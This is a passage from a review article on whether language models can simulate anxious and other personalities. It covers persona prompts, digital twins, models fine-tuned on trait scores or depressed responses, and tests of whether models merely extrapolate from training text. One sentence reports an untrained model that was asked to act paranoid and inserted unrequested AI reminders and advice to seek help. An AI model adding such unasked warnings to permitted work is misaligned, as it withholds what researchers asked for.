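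When the descriptions did affect the answers, they could produce both stereotypes and too little variety. The 80 simulated students of art and design averaged 5.86 for neuroticism, with a standard deviation of only 0.41, so nearly all of them had the highest possible score. Students of science and engineering averaged 2.03, a gap of 3.83 points, which is about twice the standard deviation of the entire real sample. Ferreira and colleagues point out that earlier research also found more neuroticism among arts students, but their own study had no real scores by field, and it is hard to believe that 80 real art students would be so uniformly anxious. GPT-4o wrote both the descriptions and the answers, so the stereotype could have entered at either step.

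The simulated difference between men and women was much more realistic, although the same sample probably exaggerated another group difference. Women scored higher on neuroticism in the real sample and in all six languages in which GPT-4o answered the questionnaire. In Spanish, the standardised difference (d) was about 0.37 in the simulation and 0.32 in the real students.

### Simulated Italian students

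In *Large language models as psychometric laboratories?*, Carpi and De Vincenzo (2026) compared 111 Italian university students with two samples of 150 simulated students generated by GPT-4 Turbo. For one sample, they repeatedly asked the model to answer as an Italian university student. For the other, they also specified the student's age, gender, field of study, housing situation and whether the student had a job. The questionnaire had two items for each Big Five trait.

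Both simulated samples averaged higher than the real students on agreeableness, extraversion and openness, and lower on conscientiousness. Low conscientiousness is unflattering, so a bias towards socially desirable answers does not fully describe these profiles, which the researchers call "normatively positive". Extraversion was too high here, whereas Ferreira's team found it much too low, so researchers evidently cannot correct the averages by subtracting a fixed error for language models.

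Answers varied least in the sample without personal details, where some items received almost the same answer every time. Adding personal details increased the variation, though not to the human level.

Adding personal details increased the spread of the simulated scores but did not make the traits correlate as they do in people. Among the real students, those higher in neuroticism tended to be lower in extraversion and openness. In the simulated sample without personal details, most correlations between traits were close to zero. With the details, the traits did correlate, but some correlations had the wrong sign, especially those involving neuroticism. Carpi and De Vincenzo summarised the match by correlating the simulated correlations with the human ones, which gave 0.37 without personal details and 0.08 with them. Five traits form only ten pairs, so this difference could easily be chance.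 It is safer to conclude that neither sample reproduced the human pattern.

Researchers simulating opinion surveys have had the same difficulty. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) lists studies in which persona prompts failed to reproduce the correlations between people's answers, including one in which simulated philosophers' views were too strongly correlated.

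### How a simulation can be accurate and still confuse people with one another

More favourable evidence comes from digital twins, which are simulated respondents that receive a particular person's earlier answers. Zhang and Ma (2026) tested them in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, mainly with a public dataset called Twin-2K-500, in which about 2,000 Americans had answered more than 500 questions. They report three results that seem hard to reconcile:

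- Across 17 tasks, the six models' answers were 68% to 72% accurate on average.
- Within one person's set of answers, the twin tended to give high and low answers to the same questions as the person did, with medium to large correlations.
- For a single question, the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers was usually below 0.30. In about half of the tasks, it was no better than random answering could produce.

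An invented example shows how all three can be true. Three people and their twins rate four statements about themselves from 1 to 5.

| Respondent | Considerate | Plans ahead | Worries a lot | Loses temper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Ana's twin | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Ben | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Ben's twin | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Cleo | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Cleo's twin | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

The twins' answers are off by half a point on average, or 87.5% accuracy on a scale with a range of 4. Each twin's profile correlates strongly with its person's profile (between 0.85 and 0.96), because most people call themselves considerate and few say they lose their temper. But for the statement about worry, the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers is zero. Ana worries most and Ben least, yet their twins give the same answer.

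A model can therefore do well on the first two measures by knowing how people in general answer each question. In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) tested this on four datasets. For each question, they predicted that each person would give the average answer of the other participants. This prediction uses no information about the person, yet it was more accurate than the language model in all four datasets. In Twin-2K-500, it scored 75.6 out of 100, compared with 72.7 for the model. When people answered the same questions again about four weeks later, their answers scored 81.6 against their earlier ones.

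Ahn and colleagues subtracted the average answer to each question and found that the models explained only 2% to 11% of the remaining differences between people. In Twin-2K-500, about 61% of those differences persisted when people answered again, so a perfect model could have explained that much, but the twins explained 5%. Inconsistent answers from participants therefore do not account for the shortfall.

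Comparing anxious and calm people requires the correlation for each question, because it shows whether the twins of more anxious people give more anxious answers.

Digital twins can partly capture differences between people on some questions. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) compared Twin-2K-500 participants with their twins on 164 outcomes from 19 new studies. The average correlation between people and their twins was only 0.20, and the twins varied less than the people on 154 of the outcomes. But for a rating of how little control people felt they had, which is closely related to anxiety, the correlation was 0.56 when the twins had a person's full record and 0.11 when they had only demographic details. Peng and colleagues picked this outcome because the contrast was so sharp, so it doesn't show how twins typically perform.

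The twins also did fairly well in Zhang and Ma's tests of personality. They predicted a person's Big Five responses better when given that person's answers on related psychological measures than when given demographic details, and their trait scores' correlations with other questionnaires were closer to those found in people. The items usually fell into five groups roughly matching the Big Five traits. However, for more than half of the items on one questionnaire, how strongly the item was linked to the rest of its trait differed between twins and people, most often for neuroticism and openness. A neuroticism score may therefore not mean quite the same thing in a twin as in a person.

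### Which explanations researchers have tested

Many researchers suspect that the later stages of training, in which developers teach a model to be helpful and pleasant, make its simulations of people less realistic. Petrov's team speculated that this training made their simulated people too agreeable and too calm. Zhang and Ma suggest it as one reason their simulated twins avoided common human errors of judgement, and say that a proper test would compare models before and after this training. Neither team ran that comparison.

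The indirect evidence is mixed. This explanation predicts the implausibly virtuous answers that simulated Spanish students gave on the lie scale, but not that they would be more neurotic and less outgoing than real students. Wang and colleagues included a model whose developers had removed moralising responses from its training examples. Its answers varied less than people's, but more than those of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Training towards agreeable answers may make flattening worse, but it is unlikely to be the only cause.

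Wang's team blame a more basic part of training, which they say rewards a model for producing the likeliest text and so discourages unusual answers. This argument is incomplete, because a model scores best on the usual training objective when its probabilities match how often each continuation occurs. A perfect model at temperature 1 would therefore be as varied as its training text, so something else must make real models narrower.

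Researchers have more thoroughly tested the explanation that short personas give the model too little information. A prompt that gives only an age and an occupation contains little information about anxiety. If that were the whole problem, fuller descriptions should solve it.

Personal information helps to some extent, provided that it is relevant. In Zhang and Ma's tests, a selection of measures related to the Big Five worked almost as well as everything known about the person. In Peng's studies, the average correlation between people and their simulated twins rose from 0.08 with no personal information to 0.15 with demographic details and 0.20 with the full record, but accuracy hardly changed. The twins with a full record also answered more like the twins with only demographic details than like the real people, which suggests that they still relied heavily on demographic stereotypes.

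Longer descriptions can even make simulations worse. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model's internal representations of different personas became more alike as the researchers added education, decision-making style and background to age and gender. In one large model, the average distance between personas fell by more than half. Predictions of how people respond to marketing were right 62% of the time with personas that had only an age and a gender, compared with 53% for detailed, automatically generated customer profiles. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues, 2026) found no clear benefit from eight demographic details, though in tests of only two small models.

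The twins' records also contained information that the models failed to use. Ahn and colleagues fitted a standard statistical model to the records in Twin-2K-500, and it explained 15% of the differences between people, about three times as much as the language model did. The statistical model had an advantage, because it could use other participants' answers to the same question to learn how each detail in a record relates to the answer. A language model has to infer that relationship from general knowledge, and apparently does so badly for many questions.

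Telling a model to imitate a person may itself reduce variety. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) compares the answers of 50 models to 1,310 questionnaire items. When the prompt asked the models to answer as a human would, their answers varied about 61% less from model to model than with a neutral prompt. This suggests that different models have learned to imitate much the same typical person, though the comparison does not measure variation between the people a single model simulates.

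## Models trained on human scores or on anxious text

A persona prompt relies on the model's existing picture of a "very anxious" person, which is often too extreme or too uniform. Some researchers therefore train the model on answers from people with different trait scores until its answers resemble theirs. Others train a model on the choices or remarks of an invented, troubled person and test whether the model also adopts the rest of that person's outlook.

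A trained model can succeed in three ways, which are easy to confuse. It can reproduce answers like those in its training data, predict how new people will answer familiar questions, or predict how people will respond to a new task for which it has seen no human data. The third would be the most useful, because a researcher who already has people's answers to a question has little need for simulated ones.

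### Replacing the description with a number

In *Beyond Persona Prompting*, Milano and Marocco (2026) trained two small open models to answer according to a person's scores on the Big Five traits. They did not study anxiety separately, so neuroticism is again the closest trait.

They used factor scores. Psychologists assume that a few underlying traits, or factors, explain why certain answers go together. People who say they worry a lot also tend to say they are easily upset, and both answers presumably reflect neuroticism. Factor analysis estimates how strongly each answer depends on each factor (its loading). A person's factor score estimates where they stand on the factor, giving more weight to the answers that reflect it best. A score of 0 is average, and a score of 1 is one standard deviation above average. A score is more precise than a verbal description such as "high", which covered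 every score from 0.5 to 1 in the verbal prompts that Milano and Marocco tested for comparison.

The data came from an online questionnaire of 50 items that 19,719 people completed around 2012. The researchers trained the models on the answers of 15,775 of them to 30 items and kept the other 20 items for testing. Training and testing were not completely separate, because the researchers calculated the factor scores from all 50 items and used the 20 test items to choose the best version of each model.

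The scores never appear in the prompt as text. A small added network converts the five numbers into eight artificial "words", which are lists of numbers like those the model uses internally for real words but which match no word in any language. These go in front of the questionnaire item. The researchers also made small trainable additions to the last 12 layers and left the original network unchanged. In the smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, everything they added came to about 0.4% of the model's size. Training adjusts only the additions, to minimise

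loss = −average of log P(answer the person gave | item, the person's five scores)

If the model gives a probability of 0.2 to the answer a person chose, which is no better than guessing among five options, that answer adds 1.61 to the sum. If the model gives it a probability of 0.5, it adds 0.69.

To create a simulated respondent, Milano and Marocco drew five scores at random from a distribution with the same averages, spread and correlations as real people's scores. They then sampled each answer from the model at a temperature of 1.

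### Training compared with prompting

The main test was whether the simulated answers depend on the five traits in the same way as people's. For each trait, the researchers compared the loadings in the two sets of answers:

congruence = Σ(λ_H × λ_S) ÷ √(Σλ_H² × Σλ_S²)

λ_H is an item's loading in the human data, λ_S is its loading in the simulated data, and Σ sums over the items. A value of 1 means the two sets of loadings are proportional. By convention, 0.85 to 0.94 is a fair match, and 0.95 or more means the factors are equivalent. The table gives the smaller model's average over the five traits, on the 20 test items and on a different 60-item questionnaire that 1,733 people answered in Czech.

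| Condition | Test items | Different questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| No trait information | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Persona prompt in words | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Persona prompt with numerical scores | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Trained model (two versions) | 0.84–0.86 | 0.79–0.80 |
| Two halves of the human sample | 0.99 | 0.98 |

Training clearly beat prompting here, but the comparison probably overstates the advantage, because Qwen2.5-1.5B is very small by current standards and a larger model would probably follow the persona prompts more closely.

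The trained models reproduced neuroticism worst of all the factors, with a congruence of 0.74 to 0.76 on both questionnaires. Two halves of the human sample agreed at 0.98 on the same test items, so short scales do not explain the models' result. Milano and Marocco advise extra caution with questionnaires about negative emotions.

The simulated correlations between traits had the right signs. For example, more neurotic simulated people were less extraverted and less conscientious. The full set of simulated correlations correlated 0.95 with the human set, but much of this agreement was built in, because the researchers drew the respondents' scores from a distribution that already contained the human correlations. Even so, the sizes of the correlations were less accurate. The published error works out at about 0.15 for a typical correlation between two traits, compared with less than 0.05 between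 two halves of the human sample. The models reproduced the human structure better on the 30 training items than on new ones. On the training items, both the congruence (0.99) and the correlations between traits were almost as close to the human data as a second human sample would be.

### Four questionnaires with no human data in training

Milano and Marocco also gave the simulated respondents questionnaires on grit (perseverance towards long-term goals), self-esteem, leadership and procrastination, none of which had been used in training. For grit, they could compare the results with those of 4,029 people who had completed the same items. Grit's correlation with conscientiousness was 0.56 in people and 0.54 in the simulation, and its correlation with neuroticism was −0.32 in people and −0.33 in the simulation. But its correlation with openness was only 0.08 in people, compared with 0.37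 in the simulation.

The error for openness reflects a halo, meaning that simulated people with one desirable quality tend to have the others as well. A halo alone can produce predictions close to the human results. The researchers tried a crude rule that used no model and assumed that desirable traits go with desirable outcomes and neuroticism with undesirable ones. Its predictions correlated 0.82 on average with the published human results, almost as high as the model's 0.87. The simulation also greatly overstated the link between neuroticism and procrastination, giving a correlation of 0.56 when the published human figure is 0.24.

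An analysis that considered all five traits at once gives better evidence, because a halo effect cannot explain its results. Conscientiousness was the strongest predictor of grit in all ten trained versions of the models, as it is in people. Neuroticism should have been the strongest predictor of self-esteem, but it was in only five of the ten.

The study's models fit their training data well and had some success on a new task, though that task was always another self-report questionnaire. The study does not show how well the models predict a particular new person, because its tests compare patterns across whole groups.

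An earlier system, *PsychAdapter* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), also used continuous scores instead of descriptions. It trained models on social media and blog posts to write like people with given Big Five, depression or life satisfaction scores. A program estimated these scores from the posts, rather than taking them from people's own questionnaire answers. Experts who sorted the generated text into low, neutral and high levels were right 87% of the time for the Big Five and 97% for depression and life satisfaction. But the low and high levels were three standard deviations from the average, which made them easy to tell apart. Only about one person in 740 scores that high. The system had no separate score for anxiety.

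### Predicting new people and new experiments

Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) report the most direct tests of prediction in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*. They trained a model called Chiron on questionnaires, personal writing and published experiments. The training data includes answers to an anxiety questionnaire and texts by people who had reported how anxious they were.

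Chiron received some of a new person's answers or writing and predicted the rest. It was right 52% of the time on average, compared with 39% to 43% for the general-purpose models tested, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. On four questionnaires that the researchers left out of this part of the training, Chiron was right 39% of the time and the other models 31% to 37%. Three of those four were not entirely new to Chiron, because they are also listed in the data for another part of its training, in which it learned to estimate trait scores.

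In a stricter test, Chiron simulated the participants in 15 experiments from which it had no human data. It got the direction of the effect right in 90% of cases, and its average error in the standardised difference, d, was 0.22. The error for three leading general-purpose models was between 1.25 and 3.90, largely because their simulated participants varied too little. Training can therefore correct much of this flattening, even on a new task.

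However, these experiments compared people who had read different scenarios, not anxious people with calm ones, and the simulated participants had no individual traits. The tests on individuals do use people's traits, but their results are averaged over 29 kinds of data, only a small part of which concerns anxiety. Ye and colleagues did not give Chiron a person's answers about anxiety and have it predict that person's behaviour in an experiment.

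An older model, Centaur, seems better suited to the gambling tasks. It is a version of Llama trained on people's choices in psychology experiments. According to *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026), it predicted new participants' choices better than specialised theories did, and it generalised to tasks it wasn't trained on. This is evidence about how people choose in general, but it doesn't show whether Centaur captures how anxious and calm people differ.

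### Training on the actions of a depressed person

Other researchers train models without any human answers. In *Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning* (Milano and Marocco, 2026), a language model wrote 1,000 everyday scenarios based on the psychiatric criteria for depression, each with two healthy responses and two depressed ones. For example, a depressed person invited to a party stays away to avoid bringing everyone down. The researchers trained two models to pick a depressed response by giving only its number. They trained other versions to pick healthy or paranoid responses.

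The training also changed how the models completed sentences unrelated to the scenarios. The researchers gave the models sentence openings from a psychological test and looked at the most probable next words. After "I feel", the healthy version of Llama-3-8B was most likely to produce "grateful" (40%), while the depressed version was most likely to produce "tired" (8%), "sad" (5%) or "nothing" (4%). The models' predictions for factual sentences, such as one about the capital of France, also shifted, but by less.

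Milano and Marocco argue that the models produced negative feelings after learning only from actions. The training was closer to that result than their argument suggests, because some of the responses stated a feeling of worthlessness along with the action. The models never had to write those words, but they had to read them to choose the right number.

As controls, the researchers trained one version to choose negative responses of any kind and another to choose at random. The comparison shows that the effect is not just a general preference for negative responses. The table shows the average probability that each version of the Qwen model gave to answers indicating symptoms.

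| Trained to choose | Depression questionnaire | Paranoia questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy responses | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Depressed responses | 0.88 | 0.26 |
| Paranoid responses | 0.23 | 0.92 |
| Any negative responses | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Random responses | 0.32 | 0.36 |

The researchers measured anxiety with a questionnaire but did not train any version of the model on anxious responses. The depressed version still scored 0.80 out of 1 for anxiety. This could be realistic, since anxiety and depression are correlated in people. But general negativity might raise anxiety scores just as much, and for the control that tests this, the researchers report results only for depression and paranoia.

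The trained models stayed in character, which was a practical advantage over prompting. When the researchers told an untrained model to act paranoid, it added reminders that it was an AI and advice to seek professional help. The study includes no human comparison, so it cannot show any of the three kinds of success. The researchers also acknowledge that their synthetic scenarios may contain stereotypes. The study does show that training on a narrow set of choices can change how a model describes itself elsewhere.

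### Training on first-person reactions

*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from a theory by Aaron Beck, the psychiatrist whose ideas underlie cognitive behavioural therapy. Beck held that a core belief about oneself shapes a person's immediate thoughts, what they notice, how they explain events and how they cope. If a model trained only on the immediate thoughts acquires something like the belief, its answers about noticing, explaining and coping should change too.

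The researchers used six beliefs in opposing pairs: being worthless or worthy, unlovable or lovable, and incapable or capable. For each belief, GPT-4o wrote roughly 343 short reactions to everyday events, very few of which named it. The researchers trained ten models on one belief at a time, then gave them a multiple-choice inventory with one reply for each belief, counting only the kinds of question that the training had not covered.

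Before training, the models chose a given belief one time in six on average. Afterwards, they chose the trained belief 31% to 41% of the time. A general shift towards negative or positive replies does not fully explain this increase, because the trained belief made up 46% to 52% of choices with the same tone, compared with the 33% expected from tone alone. The exception was training on "unlovable", which raised choices of "worthless" more than choices of "unlovable".

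The training also changed behaviour. When the researchers added an "I don't know" option to factual multiple-choice questions that both versions otherwise answered correctly, the "incapable" versions gave it an average probability of 10% to 20%, and the "capable" versions 3% to 4%. The models were not copying a phrase, since "I don't know" occurs in only four of the 343 "incapable" reactions. In *The Personality Illusion*, by contrast, persona prompts barely changed behaviour. The use of training rather than prompting does not fully explain this difference, because prompts that stated or described the belief reproduced the behavioural effects in 14 of 16 combinations of task and model.

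The study also includes people, but their results do not test the trained models. In total, 515 adults completed a Chinese version of the inventory. Those with at least moderate depression symptoms chose negative replies on 36% of the items, compared with 19% for the rest, so the inventory measures something relevant in people. These adults were not asked the factual questions, so we do not know whether those who feel incapable also withhold answers they know.

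Where the human and model results can be compared, they differ. People who chose one negative belief in one part of the inventory were almost as likely to choose a different negative belief in another part as the same one, whereas the models' negative beliefs were more distinct. The models' beliefs also depended little on the situation, while a person's sense of being incapable, like trait anxiety, presumably shows more in some situations than in others. When the researchers corrected one model's scores for how probable each reply was after a neutral prompt, the shift fell from about 22 points to 6 and was no longer specific to the trained belief.

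None of the six beliefs is about danger, the belief that would most naturally correspond to anxiety, so the study does not show what training on anxious reactions would do. It also does not show any of the three kinds of success with human data, because a language model wrote all the training examples.

### From a real person's scores to a life story and back

Wigler, Tsfasman and Matej Hrkalovic (2026), in *Stories of Your Life as Others*, kept to prompting but gave the model far more to work with. They used the scores of 290 real people on a 60-item personality questionnaire and nine other scales, including one for anxiety in social situations. Their round trip has three steps:

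1. Claude Opus 4.6 turns a person's scores and some facts about their life into a description of about 1,000 words.
2. GPT-4.1 plays the person described in a life-story interview of 24 questions, producing about 8,000 words.
3. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads only the interview and fills in the questionnaires for the narrator.

If the scores from the last step match the real person's, the process has preserved information about their personality. For the six main traits, the correlation between original and recovered scores averaged 0.75. When people take a similar questionnaire twice, about two weeks apart, the correlation is around 0.89. For social anxiety, the recovered scores correlated 0.56 with the originals and accounted for just under a third of the differences between people. No sentence in the stories closely copied a questionnaire item.

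The prompts also had to overcome the models' usual answers. Without a persona, three models rated themselves between 1.0 and 1.3 out of 5 for emotionality, a trait that includes fearfulness and worry, compared with a human average of 3.3.

The stories could be unrealistic despite the high recovery rate. One model could express anxiety through a stock image, such as a knot in the chest, and another could recognise it, even if few anxious people talk that way. Wigler and colleagues cite earlier research in which a program estimated personality from real people's life stories with correlations of only about 0.40. They caution against comparing the results directly because they generated their own stories to express a personality. Their higher figure may still reflect caricature, as with the unusually revealing social media posts in Serapio-García and colleagues' study.

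The researchers also compared the stories with real behaviour, which few other persona studies do. For 248 of the participants, they had recordings of at least three short conversations with possible partners for a joint task. Language models rated both the stories and the conversations for ten features, such as warmth, vulnerability and emotional tone. Participants' story and conversation ratings were only weakly correlated, from 0.08 for humour to 0.27 for vulnerability. Wigler and colleagues count nine of the ten correlations as significant, but only five meet the threshold they set to correct for running ten tests.

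Even these modest correlations may be too high. The facts about each person's life in the first step came from transcripts of conversations in the same dataset, so a participant who talked about an illness or a new job could have received a story with a similar emotional tone, whatever their trait scores. Repeating the comparison with stories based on scores alone would show whether this raised the correlations.

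The most promising result for anxiety is that the stories of more emotional people swung more between positive and negative passages (a correlation of 0.30). More emotional people's tone also varied more from one real conversation to the next, though the correlation was weaker (0.17). The swings in the stories are better evidence than a story full of worry, because few writers of a persona prompt would think to ask for them.

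This study did not train a model. The round trip also does not predict anything about new people, because the recovered scores are the ones that went into the prompt. As with the simulated patients who received real people's symptoms, the human data supplied the pattern and the model put it into words. The conversations come closest to a new task, although they used facts taken from the transcripts. Wigler and colleagues did not use the social anxiety scores when they compared the conversations, although socially anxious people might be expected to behave differently when meeting a possible partner.

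## Whether training text explains the results

In the life-story study, one model might simply have recognised the stock images that another had used for anxiety. The same doubt applies to most of the matches described so far. Textbooks, research papers and forum posts describe how anxious people feel, how they answer questionnaires and how they behave in well-known experiments. A model could produce a match by extrapolating from such text, without any process that resembles anxiety.

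Lin calls this problem mechanistic substitution. When a person agrees with "I feel anxious in social situations", psychologists assume the answer comes from a tendency to see such situations as threatening. A model can agree just because those words often occur together. Lin compares this to the case of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its handler's involuntary movements.

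Lin also describes a language model that succeeded in this way. Llama 2 70B, an old model from Meta, did better than people and GPT-4 on a test about social blunders because it was biased towards saying the person who made the blunder had not known better. When researchers added stories implying that the person did know, the model failed to adjust. The original test could not reveal this bias because it led to the right answer in the original stories.

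### Forecasts and claims about mechanism

Whether training text explains the results matters more for claims about how anxiety works than for predictions of how people will react. Suppose a clinic wants to know whether a new appointment letter will worry anxious patients more than the old one. If a model has predicted such reactions correctly before, the clinic can use its prediction without knowing how the model produces it. But a psychologist might find that a breathing exercise lowers a model's anxiety score and conclude that the exercise interrupts worry. The score does not support that conclusion if the model only writes what usually follows a breathing exercise in its training text.

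Language models have predicted the results of some human studies well. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 simulate the participants in 70 American survey experiments. The predicted effects correlated 0.85 with the 476 real ones, and were at least as accurate as human forecasts. According to *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025), some of the experiments were unpublished, so GPT-4 could not simply have remembered the results of those. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, in *Can large language models help predict results*, found that GPT-4 matched 119 human experts in forecasting the results of a large study of emotions, gender and social perceptions, though GPT-3.5 did not.

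The survey experiments measured how different messages affected Americans in general, so we can't use this record to judge how well models predict differences between anxious and calm people. Predicted effects can also correlate highly with the real ones and still be much too large, as Ye and colleagues found with newer general-purpose models. Predictions about anxious people therefore need to be checked against how anxious people actually respond.

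*Modelling the impact of environmental and social determinants on mental health* cites the experiments with anxious text as a sign that models can mimic human cognitive processes. This claim goes beyond predicting a model's answers to explaining how the model produces them, and the questionnaire scores and changed answers don't establish it.

### What a claim about a shared process needs

In *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, posted in November 2026, Schulz and Scheuber propose three criteria for the necessary evidence: cause, alternatives and correspondence.

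To meet the cause criterion, researchers have to show that an experience changed something in the model. They can compare the model with an identical copy that did not have the experience, and they should record whether the change persists after the model is reset. For the alternatives criterion, they have to rule out explanations other than a process shared with people. Extrapolation from text is the most important of these for a language model, but the order of the answer options or general damage to the network could also explain the change. For the correspondence criterion, they have to show that the change fits one theory of the human process and not its rivals.

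Research on learned helplessness shows why correspondence is hard to establish. Martin Seligman and Steven Maier found that dogs given shocks they could not control later failed to escape shocks they could have ended. One theory was that the dogs had learned that their actions made no difference. A rival theory was that passivity is the normal response to prolonged shock, and that animals with some control learn to suppress it. Decades of shock experiments could not show which theory was right, because both predict a passive dog.

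Researchers separated the theories by silencing part of the prefrontal cortex in rats that could end their shocks by turning a wheel. If animals have to learn helplessness, these rats should have been fine, because they had control. If control instead works by suppressing passivity through that part of the brain, they should have become passive. A day later, they were as passive as rats that had no control. A model's high score on an anxiety questionnaire is as ambiguous as the dogs' passivity, because it fits almost any theory of anxiety.

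Schulz and Scheuber also distinguish three ways of producing a state in a machine. The first is description, where the model reads about the state, as in a trauma story or a persona prompt. The second is consequences, where the model acts and is rewarded or fails, without being told how to feel. The third is perturbation, where researchers directly change the network or its internal activity.

The objection applies most strongly to description, because the text that produces the state also makes the answers predictable. Perturbation avoids part of the problem, because the text stays the same in every condition and so can't explain differences between them. However, researchers usually build emotion vectors from emotional writing, so a vector may just make the model imitate a frightened character it learned from text.

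### Asking other models to predict the result

To test for extrapolation, Schulz and Scheuber ask other language models to predict an experiment's result. These forecasting models read the same text as the model under study and are told what the researchers will measure. They then predict, separately, how a healthy adult and a model would score after reading the text. At least two forecasting models should be used, from developers other than the developer of the model under study. A copy of that model would be a poor forecaster, because a correct prediction might only mean that the same network had answered the same question twice.

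If the forecasts get the direction and size of an effect right, we can't tell from the experiment whether the model is in a state like anxiety or is just continuing the text. It might still be in such a state, since a model that used the same process as people would give the same answers.

Schulz and Scheuber asked four models to predict how a person would respond to the texts in Ben-Zion and colleagues' experiment, in which GPT-4's anxiety score rose after trauma stories and fell after relaxation texts. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, and all four said they did not know the study. Schulz and Scheuber did not count GPT-4o's forecasts because it comes from the same developer as GPT-4. The other three models predicted the direction and size of the rise and the fall, but did not reproduce the scores for each condition.

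The researchers also repeated the experiment on all four models, and the scores rose and fell in each. Claude's scores repeatedly fell further after the relaxation texts than any of the models had forecast. That makes Claude a good candidate for studying its internal activity, but the larger fall is not in itself evidence of anxiety. The researchers did not find the fall that Ben-Zion and colleagues had found after the vacuum cleaner manual, so it may have been specific to the 2023 version of GPT-4.

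The forecasts were about people, but there are no human scores yet to check them against. Real readers would probably score far below GPT-4's average of 67.8. If so, GPT-4 and the three forecasting models all exaggerated in the same way. That would be stronger evidence of extrapolation than if they had all matched human scores, because a process like human anxiety could not explain a shared error.

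The result is also limited because a model can fail to recall a study that was in its training data, and because Schulz and Scheuber have tested only one published experiment. Still, it shows that the experiment's results do not require an anxiety-like state.

The same reasoning applies to treatments given as text. In Wekenborg and colleagues' data, the mindfulness exercise lowered the ratings by more than half even in models that had not first read an emotional text. A calm passage apparently makes low ratings likely whether or not distress was induced first.

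Forecasts don't work for models that acquired a state through further training, because there is no story or prompt for another model to read. Schulz and Scheuber suggest using a "told copy" instead, which is the original model given the training examples or an account of the training to read, without further training. If the told copy changes in the same way as the trained model, the experiment can't distinguish the effect of training from the effect of a description.

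Wu and colleagues ran a similar test, comparing training on first-person reactions with prompts about the same beliefs. The prompts reproduced most of the behavioural effects, which suggests that text about a belief was usually enough to produce them without the training.

### Forty-three studies

Schulz and Scheuber then applied their criteria to 43 published studies that use psychiatric terms for a machine or try to produce a comparable state in one. The table shows how the researchers produced the state.

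| Field | Description | Description and consequences | Consequences | Perturbation | No state produced | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion and psychiatry in language models | 14 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 25 |
| AI safety | 8 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 11 |
| Agents that learn by trial and error | 0 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| All studies | 22 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 43 |

No study of a machine trained on text ruled out extrapolation from that text with a forecast or a told copy. In nine of the 43 studies, extrapolation could not explain the results, because the machine had never learned from text or because every condition received the same input. Another 27 did not test for extrapolation, and the remaining seven produced no state. In 13 of the 43, the published data supported an explanation other than a shared process. In 12 of those 13, a description, an instruction or a change in the content of the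 input was enough to reproduce at least part of the effect.

One study shows how easily a description of what is being studied can end up in the prompt. Researchers let chatbots set their own bets on a slot machine. This resembles an animal experiment because the chatbots win and lose as a result of their choices. But half of the prompts also said that the machine might have hidden patterns. The researchers were partly studying the belief that one can find such patterns, and the reasoning they counted as an illusion of control was most prominent with those prompts.

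Only three studies compared a psychiatric theory with its rivals, and none reached a conclusive result. In one, on disorganised speech in psychosis, neither of two theories alone fitted the results. Another compared theories of depression by counting symptoms afterwards, but the researchers should have worked out in advance what each theory predicted.

The other was Schulz's own experiment on learned helplessness. Pairs of identical small language models performed the same actions and received the same number of rewards, but only one model's rewards depended on what it did. In all 16 pairs, the model with control later learned a new task faster. The design is promising because the other models received no text saying they were helpless, but Schulz did not test a copy that was told it was helpless. None of the three studies was about anxiety.

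Claude Opus 5.5 rated the studies from their full texts, and GPT-6 Astra rated them again without seeing the first ratings. They agreed on the final classification of 41 studies but less often on the alternatives criterion, and no person has checked their work. This weakens the finer ratings more than the main finding, because seeing whether a study included a forecast or a told copy takes little judgement.

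### The comparison with laboratory animals

Researchers who want to use language models in psychiatry don't necessarily claim that the models feel anything. In Nautilus' *Does Your Chatbot Need a Therapist?* (2026), Wekenborg compares the models to laboratory animals. Scientists can switch off a gene in a mouse and see behaviour that looks a little like borderline personality disorder. Nobody would say that the mouse has the disorder, but researchers can still study some aspects of the disorder and see how a treatment affects them.

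Wekenborg thinks models have an advantage over mice because they can answer questions about how they "feel". They also allow tests that would be unethical with vulnerable patients. Her colleague Jakob Kather, quoted by TU Dresden, adds that researchers can repeat identical conditions as often as they need.

Trott, in *Should psycholinguists use LLMs as "model organisms"?*, sets out the general argument over model organisms. Results from animals may not apply to people, and much of the animal research has used only males. Defenders of this research answer that some data are better than none, provided researchers generalise cautiously and follow up with studies of people.

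The reply is that a rat that stops trying to escape cannot be imitating depressed people, because it knows nothing about them, so the resemblance is informative. A language model was trained on text about depression, about the questionnaire and perhaps about the experiment, so it could be imitating. Its ability to answer questions is a doubtful advantage for the same reason. The neurosurgeon Héctor Aceituno Cea told Science Media Centre Spain that people answer these scales by reporting what they feel, whereas a model follows the script that its context suggests.

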